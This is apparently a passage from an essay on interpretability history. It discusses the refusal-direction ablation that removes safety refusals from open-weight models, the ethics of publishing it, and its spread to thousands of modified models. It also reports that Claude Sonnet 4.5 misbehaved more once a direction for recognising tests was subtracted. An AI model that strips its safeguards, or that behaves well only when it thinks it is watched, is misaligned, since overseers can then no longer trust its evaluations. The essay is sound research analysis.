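He now thinks he was wrong about this, and that the paper had a large effect because it had a compelling application. Removing refusal is easy to do with interpretability methods and hard to fake, so it persuades people that the methods have found something real. Many readers had never encountered the idea that concepts are often directions. For a while, people often named the paper when he asked what had drawn them to the field. He often meets people who wrongly believe that it introduced steering vectors, and he admits that the group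 accidentally got some of the credit for a much broader finding. He also says it inspired at least some research at every leading AI company, a claim outsiders can't easily check.

This is one person's recollection of a success, but documents from 2024 support the main points. The preview described the disappointing search for a circuit. It also called the experiments on inducing refusal unsurprising, because Zou and colleagues had already used a harmfulness direction to raise Vicuna 13B's refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. The day after the preview appeared, following a discussion in the comments about what was new, the group added a related work section that lists six papers from 2023 alone that had used directions to steer models.

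"Standard wisdom" here describes what an experienced researcher expected of most concepts, but nobody had established it for refusal. Panickssery and colleagues had not shown this for open-ended replies with their earlier vector. The expectation was also only partly right, since Wollschläger and colleagues later found several independent refusal directions.

### Whether the group should have published

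The preview described a way to remove refusal permanently from models whose weights are public, so the group had to consider whether publishing it would do harm. They argued that it added no new risk, because earlier researchers had shown that anyone could cheaply undo safety training by fine-tuning a model on malicious examples, and because every chat model they studied had a public base model without safety training. They thought the result was worth sharing as further evidence that existing safety training is brittle. In the full paper, Arditi and colleagues were slightly more cautious, accepting that their method makes it marginally easier to jailbreak open models, but they did not think it substantially changed the risk of releasing them.

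In the later comment, the supervisor also recalls that he had expected little demand for an easier way to remove refusals. He had assumed that anyone who really wanted a model without refusals would fine-tune one, and that one such person would be enough because everyone else could download the result.

He was wrong about the demand. By the time of the comment, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had about 5,000 models whose names showed they were made with an adapted version of the technique. Three had more than 100,000 downloads each. He supposes that the method spread because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning and because other people wrote good software and tutorials for it. The ease and lower cost would matter most to hobbyists with little computing power. He still believes that jailbroken open models would have been available anyway. He had hoped that the paper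 would make people more aware of how fragile the safeguards of open models are, and thinks it probably did, but he doesn't know whether that awareness changed anything. He considers all of these effects minor compared with the paper's effect on research.

If people made thousands of models because the technique was cheaper than fine-tuning, some of those models would probably not exist without it. The supervisor can still be right that the technique made little difference, if it only matters whether a good model has at least one unrestricted version. For a popular model, someone would almost certainly have made one by fine-tuning. For a less popular model, or in the first days after a release, there might be no unrestricted version without the easier method.

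A critic of publication could also object that the inventors of a new method for removing safeguards can always say the risk existed before, because each method is only a little easier than the last. A long series of these small steps may still let anyone do what used to require expertise. The comparison with base models has a similar weakness, since it holds only as long as developers release base models together with the chat models, and a base model is less convenient to use because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions.

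The conflict goes beyond this one paper, because explaining how a safeguard works often shows how to disable it. Developers could respond by training models so that no single direction controls refusal. That might strengthen the safeguard, but it could also make refusal harder to study.

In defence of publishing, one can argue that the decision to release a model matters far more than the publication of any technique. If a model would be dangerous without its refusals, its developer should not release the weights and rely on nobody finding a way to remove the refusals. Keeping the method secret would have left people with too much confidence in a weak safeguard. This defence is strong in principle, but the benefit depends on developers or governments acting on the warning, and the supervisor could not point to a case where they had.

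The Hugging Face figures count names and downloads, not people or harmful uses. Some of the 5,000 models may be copies of the same model in different formats, and some users may only have wanted fewer refusals of harmless requests. The paper probably increased the number of modified models, but there is no good estimate of its effect on serious misuse. That effect would also grow as open models became more capable, so a judgement that was reasonable for the models of 2024 may not hold for later ones.

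### Exploration with a time limit

The refusal project has since become an example in a wider dispute about how interpretability researchers should choose their work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now picks problems it thinks matter for the safe development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at a human level. It wants each project to have a larger goal, which it calls a "North Star", and a "proxy task", which is a test on current models that measures progress towards that goal.

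The team distinguishes focused projects, which start from a proxy task, from exploratory ones, which start from curiosity and need a task only at the end. For exploratory projects, it recommends choosing a setting where useful discoveries seem likely, such as the behaviour of reasoning models, and setting a time limit in advance. The team itself aims for two weeks. Researchers can follow whatever interests them within that limit, but should stop every few days to ask what they have found. They then look for a task that tests their idea. If they can't find one, they may extend the time limit once and should then move on.

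The task can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention. One of the team's examples is predicting that removing the refusal direction will jailbreak a model. This prediction is about the model's behaviour, so anyone can check it without accepting the theory first.

The team's main reason for these rules is its experience with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress mostly by how accurately they reproduced the activations. In hindsight, the team thinks this taught it little, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the method to be useful. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected probes built on these features to work better on new kinds of data, but they mostly did not.

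The Google DeepMind team's main example of success is a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that the model never misbehaved in its existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic subtracted a direction for this awareness, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had computed the direction from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The Google DeepMind team acknowledges that the direction might contain something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it might have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal, but the team doesn't think this happened.

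However, Lindsey's group started this project with a question rather than a proxy task. According to Google DeepMind's account, they wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. In another project, on the character that a chat model adopts as an assistant, researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They found a direction that seemed to represent the character, and only then asked whether it could protect against jailbreaks. Lindsey considers objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful before that. The Google DeepMind team accepts that exploring in this way has worked unusually well for his group. It attributes the success to good judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot to discover, and doesn't expect most researchers to have these advantages.

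The team also describes a project by Javier Ferrando and Obeso, who had worked on the refusal paper. While studying why models hallucinate facts, they found by chance that some features were active for names the model could recall facts about, and others for names it couldn't. Here, too, the researchers found their test after the discovery. Steering with these features made models give made-up answers where they would normally decline, or decline questions they could easily have answered.

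### The objection from scientific breakthroughs

In the discussion under Google DeepMind's post, one critic argues that this kind of planning steers people away from important science. He writes that it is almost impossible to say in advance what good the greatest discoveries will do. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had worked out the theory, and considering only plans that would bring benefits within ten years.

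The team anticipated something like this objection and concedes much of it. It agrees that undirected research has sometimes been very fruitful, says its members disagree about how much of it there should be, and wants part of the field to continue with it. But it thinks researchers already do more of this work than its value justifies, because they enjoy it. The disagreement is therefore about whether the next researcher to enter the field should do undirected research.

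Another participant replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that many people expect such work to reduce the risks from AI substantially. The critic then clarified that he wanted more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and let people know in advance whether a safety method will work. He did not claim that everyone will die unless somebody understands intelligence from first principles, but he thought engineering without that understanding might succeed only with luck.

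A third commenter questioned the defence of curiosity by asking whether curiosity had also driven the AI progress that now worries people. The critic answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, but that the field put this aim on hold when it began optimising large neural networks for measurable performance. He admitted that such explanations are easy to construct afterwards.

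Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for the critic's general claim, because people remember them for succeeding and forget equally curious contemporaries who found nothing. They do show that a rule requiring a foreseen use would have excluded some very important work. But the Google DeepMind team doesn't require a foreseen use for exploratory projects. It asks for a test at the end, and both theories would have met a requirement for predictions that others could check, although not within two weeks.

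The refusal project also doesn't clearly support either side. A strict time limit might have led the group to abandon the search for a circuit and find the single direction sooner, or it might have ended the project before Arditi had the partial results that gave him the idea. The decisive step was a concrete test of the kind the team recommends, but the researchers came to it after a failed exploration, not by following a plan.

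A method can also pass such a test without answering the original question. The ablation experiments succeeded in 2024 but did not show what the direction represents or whether it is the only one. Researchers needed further experiments to answer those questions, such as Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal, and these were mostly aimed at understanding. If researchers had judged the work only by how well it controlled refusal, they could reasonably have stopped at the first paper and kept a simpler account than the evidence supports.

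The team's use of the refusal project as an example isn't independent evidence for its approach either, because Nanda supervised that project and participants in the discussion treat the post as his. In his comment on the project, Nanda says that the paper's success fits his later preference for pragmatic work but did little to cause it.

### Selection and what would have happened anyway

The studies of truth and refusal are well known because other researchers went on to use them, so they are a poor sample for judging how often curiosity-driven work succeeds. Suppose that a field runs 300 exploratory projects, of which 6 succeed, and 50 focused ones, of which 3 succeed. The focused projects have the higher success rate, 6% compared with 2%, but two-thirds of the successes are exploratory, so a history of the field's successes would make exploration look like the better method. Comparing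 the two approaches requires knowing about the failures, which researchers rarely publish. The circuit search and the work on sparse autoencoders are known partly because the people involved went on to do something more successful.

The value of even a successful project depends on what would have happened without it. By April 2024, most of the ingredients of the refusal result existed. Li and colleagues had shifted attention heads along a truth direction, and Panickssery and colleagues had computed a refusal vector. Zou and colleagues had argued that studying representations might be more productive than studying circuits, a change of approach the refusal group later made too. Zou's group had also tried a defence that strengthened a harmfulness direction when an adversarial suffix weakened it. Belrose and colleagues had introduced "concept scrubbing", which erases a linearly represented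 concept at every layer of a model, and applied it to parts of speech and gender bias.

So much parallel work was under way that someone else would probably have removed refusal in this way before long. The group showed that it works on open-ended replies in 13 models, using a method simple enough for others to repeat. If the supervisor is right that the paper drew many people into the field, that may have been its main effect. This would still be substantial, even if others would have made the same discovery.

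Citations are a poor guide to this, because a paper can be cited for many reasons. More than two dozen forum posts and comments link to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They include newsletters and a discussion of a proposed Californian law on AI, which don't clearly depend on the result. They also include an experiment two weeks later that clearly does, because it applied the ablation to an AI agent.

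A better test is whether developers could have built a later tool with the methods that existed before the paper. They probably could not have built Yu and colleagues' adversarial training, because it relies on the finding that removing the refusal direction imitates a jailbreak. Lee and colleagues' conditional steering depends less on the paper. A forum post about conditional steering links to the preview, but the method's behaviour vector comes from contrasting refusals with helpful replies, and researchers were already computing vectors from such contrasts in 2023.

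By the same test, the lie detectors depended little on the work on truth. Apollo trained its probes partly on instruction pairs like those of Zou and colleagues, and used no statements about cities. The misuse probes that companies have described depend even less on either line of research. Linear classifiers on a network's activations are older than both, and developers can train one with just labelled examples of harmful text. They could have built these probes even if nobody had looked for a truth or refusal direction, although the research may have made them more confident that such a simple method would work.
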